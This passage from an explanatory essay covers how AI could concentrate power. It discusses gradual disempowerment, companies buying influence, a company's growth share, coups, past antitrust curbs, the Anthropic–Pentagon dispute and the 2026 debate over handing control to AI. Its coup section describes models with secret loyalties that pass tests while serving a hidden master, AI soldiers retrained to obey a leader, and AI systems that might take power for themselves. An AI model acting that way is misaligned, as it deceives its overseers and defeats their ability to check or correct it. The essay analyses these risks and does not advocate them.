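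*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments would replace people to avoid being overtaken by competitors that did. Companies that gained would spend money on shaping laws and public opinion, making it increasingly hard for governments to protect people's jobs. Like Rudolf, the paper reasons that institutions have served people largely because they couldn't run without them. Carvalho expects that elites would then have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education.

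Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. Most have stopped working and few could fight, yet rich democracies treat them fairly well, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. The vote may therefore protect people even when the state doesn't need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections also depend on people's cooperation, because people have to count the votes and remove a defeated leader who refuses to leave.

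Replacing officials with AI may also be harder than it looks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even human-level AI would not produce a truly "post-human bureaucracy". They see AI as a way of reorganising relationships among people, like markets and bureaucracies before it, and expect the results to be messy. They describe language models as loosely approximating human reasoning, which seems to underrate them given the mathematics that models did later in 2026. But a ministry also has to decide whose interests count and who takes the blame, and more capable AI doesn't settle either question.

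### Buying influence

Rich people already buy influence, and some have held office. Andrew Mellon served as treasury secretary while still directing one of America's largest industrial empires, according to The Economist.

80,000 Hours thinks AI could make influence much easier to buy. An AI company could run a separate campaign to win over each member of Congress, offering money and better AI help at the next election. Many people might also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the company that built them, whether or not anyone intended that bias.

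In an invented scenario in the guide, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council, and Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. The president later proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake America, and the proposal fails. When citizens ask their own AI systems about the merger, the systems defend it, because Apex and its merger partner built most of them.

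The scenario works only if AI is much better at persuading people than people are at resisting it, and 80,000 Hours admits that nobody knows whether it will be. Its weakest assumption is that the company would have no capable opponents. Banks, newspapers and rival AI companies also have money and AI systems, and most of them would lose out if one company controlled the government. The scenario avoids this problem by having two companies, which soon become one, advise nearly everyone who might object.

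AI companies have also had trouble buying goodwill. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). An unpopular industry can still get favourable laws when voters aren't paying attention, but that is difficult when it is in the news every day.

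### Outgrowing everyone else

A company that became richer than the rest of the world combined wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Existing governments might survive, but 80,000 Hours doubts they could carry out important decisions the company disliked.

If a company starts with a share $s_0$ of world output and grows at a rate $g$ a year while everyone else grows at $w$, then after $t$ years its share $s_t$ is given by

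$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g}{1+w}\right)^t$$

No company earns even 1% of world output today. If one reached 1% and then grew 50% a year, the time it needed would depend mostly on how fast everyone else was growing:

| Growth of everyone else | Years until the company has half of world output | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12 | 24 |
| 20% a year | 21 | 41 |
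| 40% a year | 67 | 133 |

If AI companies keep most of the value their systems create, the rest of the world may keep growing at close to the rate in the top row, but if buyers keep most of it, they can invest it and grow quickly too. So this route works only if the competition view is wrong. The company would also have to stay ahead for decades, and Anthropic's lead in November 2026 lasted about a week.

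The least convincing step is the assumption that governments would let a company grow to half of world output. Long before then, it would need enormous amounts of land, electricity and metal, all inside some country's borders. A country could outgrow the others more easily, because it doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own territory. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that the leader in AI could claim resources in space first, though it isn't clear that this would bring a lasting advantage.

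A company could be dangerous well before it outgrew the rest of the world economy. According to Wiblin, Ball worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, nearly 29 times SpaceX's value when it listed.

### Seizing power

An old-fashioned coup needs a lot of people to keep a secret and follow illegal orders. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 20 people stays secret 82% of the time, one of 100 people 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 people almost never. (Real plotters influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, but each extra person still adds risk.)

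With AI, a small group might get the force without the people. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to do it:

- The armed forces could train their AI systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves a hidden master. If that model helps to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A company or country with a large lead in hacking could take over other people's military systems, or switch them off.

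Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups discusses similar risks and also warns about leaders who keep the most dangerous AI abilities to themselves. In a more extreme scenario, an AI workforce is so far ahead of everyone else that it can outplan a whole country or secretly build an army.

AI soldiers would also probably obey or refuse an order together. If 1,000 human soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 100 of them will refuse, whereas 1,000 drones running copies of the same model would probably either all fire or all refuse. A model that reliably refuses unlawful orders could therefore be a better safeguard than a human army, but anyone who could retrain it could remove the safeguard from every drone at once.

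This route depends on armed forces handing a lot of weapons to AI systems that few people control, and on testers missing the problem. Generals have good reasons to be careful, though fear of a rival might make them rush. The plotters might not need many weapons, however, because a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. They would have to trust their AI systems completely, since nobody else could stop those systems from taking power for themselves. Even if the plot succeeded, it would give them control of only one government.

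Owning an AI company isn't necessary for controlling people or governments. A president who personally controls drones is better placed to stage a coup than a shareholder who owns half of the company that made them.

### How governments curbed earlier owners

In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to be split into 34 companies for violating antitrust law. Rockefeller's shares became shares in the new companies, and a boom in their price made him a billionaire five years later. The ruling greatly reduced one management's control over the oil industry but didn't make Rockefeller any poorer.

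J. P. Morgan's case is closer to the fears about AI, because the government did depend on him. During the panic of 1907 he personally acted as America's central bank. In 1913, partly so that the country wouldn't need another rescue like that, Congress created the Federal Reserve, a public institution that could do what Morgan had done. Congress didn't take anything from his bank. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for governments to have enough computers and good enough models of their own that no company was indispensable.

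The Microsoft case was the least successful of the three. A judge ordered the company's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order and Microsoft stayed intact. In The Economist's view, the experience still chastened the company.

All three curbs relied on the government having enough time. The Microsoft case took about three years from the lawsuit to the appeal ruling. In that time, a company that grows 10% a year becomes a third larger, while one that triples every year becomes 27 times as large. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew even faster in the year to September 2026, by about twelvefold. 80,000 Hours worries that if AI progress got fast enough, elections could also come too rarely to matter.

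The curbs also relied on people obeying the courts. Standard Oil's managers, bankers and clerks would not have helped Rockefeller defy the Supreme Court. An owner with a loyal AI workforce wouldn't need managers or clerks, but would still need electricity, chips and customers. Most AI wealth consists of shares, which a court can reassign by having a register changed. For now, ignoring a court order would harm an AI company almost as much as it would an oil company.

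Some other limits on owners depended more directly on workers. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states to hold off the threat of socialist revolution. That threat would weaken if soldiers and workers were no longer needed. A court's power to break up a company depends less on strikes, so antitrust law might outlast the conditions that produced the welfare state. But someone still has to enforce it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from one company may not want to use it against that company.

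### What a government can do to an AI company

A dispute between Anthropic and the American Defense Department has tested how far a government can use its purchasing decisions to pressure a company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

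The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and barring contractors from using them in defence work.

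Anthropic couldn't make the Pentagon buy a model on its terms, and the Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic drop those terms. The label doesn't seem to have crippled the company, whose revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the whole contract was worth about one day's revenue. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, since some defence contractors presumably stopped using Claude even for work where the law still allowed it.

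The Pentagon could do without Claude because it had other suppliers. The Economist describes Altman and Musk as more enthusiastic about military use than Amodei is. If only one company had been able to do the work, the government would have depended on it as it had depended on Morgan, and might have seized the company instead of dropping it.

The judges in the majority also saw that an AI company keeps some power over a product after selling it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. A rifle maker can't control what its rifles are fired at after it sells them, but an AI company can change its next model, and it can change the current one too if that model runs on the company's own computers.

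Governments have stronger tools than procurement. They can use export controls to restrict which foreigners a company may sell to, and the American government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In major wars, governments have nationalised factories or put them under state control. During the Second World War, Ford's car factories switched to building bombers. Carvalho thinks governments may make the leading AI companies partners in the security state, even in peacetime.

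Automation would make seizing an AI laboratory more attractive to a government. A government that seized one today would get the computers and the models, but the researchers could resign, and within a year the laboratory might be far behind. If AI systems did the research, the government could keep the laboratory running without the researchers or the owner. Data centres also make seizure easier, because they are enormous, can't be moved, and depend on the local power supply.

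Rules meant to restrain companies can therefore help officials take control themselves, as 80,000 Hours warns. Ball wants companies, governments and citizens to hold one another in check, as the American founders intended for the branches of government. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because that would let any malicious person do great harm. Ball works for one of the companies, so it is not surprising that he prefers a balance in which companies stay strong, but the danger he describes from governments is real.

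### What a country with most of the compute could do to others

Carvalho compares cutting off a country's access to AI to a national strike. If AI systems rented from American companies do a fifth of a country's work, that fifth could stop overnight, and the people who used to do it may no longer be available or may have forgotten how. In an ordinary strike, the strikers lose their wages and eventually want to go back to work, but the American companies might lose only a small part of their revenue.

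The country could fall back on open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. But it would need somewhere to run them, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If its own data centres could handle half of the work AI had been doing, the country would lose a tenth of its total work in the cut-off instead of a fifth. This is the practical case for Carvalho's proposal that advanced countries outside the United States develop their own AI systems, and for 80,000 Hours' suggestion of building more data centres in other democracies.

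America also depends on other countries, mainly for chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that print them. But a customer who loses access to a model feels it the same day, while a country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. America's threat to cut off access to its models would weaken after America used it against one country, because the others would spend heavily to make sure it couldn't do the same to them.

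### Who controls the models

A government, a chief executive or a board could decide on Carvalho's strike. Most owners of AI companies wouldn't make that decision, because they hold only title, which gives them a legal claim to part of the profits and a vote that rarely changes anything.

| | Claim to the profits | Can choose the managers | Can decide what the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pension fund with 1% of Alphabet | 1% | No, since two founders have most of the votes | No |
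| Altman at OpenAI | None | No | Largely, while the board keeps him |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | About 13% | Yes, with 61% of the votes | Largely |
| Musk at SpaceX | About half | Yes | Largely |

Someone can have great power over AI without being rich, or own a fortune in AI shares without having any power over it. If the shares of AI companies were spread across millions of pension savers, wealth would be much less concentrated, but the same few executives could still instruct the models. Public stakes in AI companies have the same limitation unless they carry voting rights that somebody uses.

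OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days he returned and most of the directors left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the threat worked because the staff could ruin the company by leaving. If AI had been doing their work, the outcome would have depended on who controlled access to the AI systems.

Staff are also a check on what executives can do in secret. An engineer who noticed a hidden loyalty in a model could refuse to release it or tell a journalist. Staff may have fewer chances to notice as people do less of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude already wrote over 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still review and direct that work, so the number who would have to cooperate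 in a plot has probably fallen by much less than 90%.

### The argument of November 2026

Executives could also lose control to the models, or give it to them. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should give AI control. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. By her account, they think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping the decisions in human hands becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over these decisions to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that it saves lives.

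Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

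Two of his rivals opposed any handover, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern, which he distinguishes from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also thinks companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including those that threaten severe job disruption. He accused rival executives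 of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Both sides had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements, and thinks the criticism came largely from OpenAI. The executives' stated positions are very similar, since they all want people to stay in charge and all sell systems that do more and more of the work.

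There is better evidence that people in the industry expect a handover than that they want one. Ball calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes a builder at a large AI laboratory who told her he didn't prefer rule by AI but couldn't see any other outcome once superintelligence arrived. Interviews and impressions like these can't show how common the view is.

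Mowshowitz thinks the companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of is at least as bad. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government also gets harder to apply as the tasks get larger. Drafting a national budget is a task, and so are forecasting its effects and explaining it to the finance minister who has to sign it. If she can't check the AI's reasoning, her signature gives her little control over the budget. The company that trained the AI may have more, if the AI still does what the company wants.
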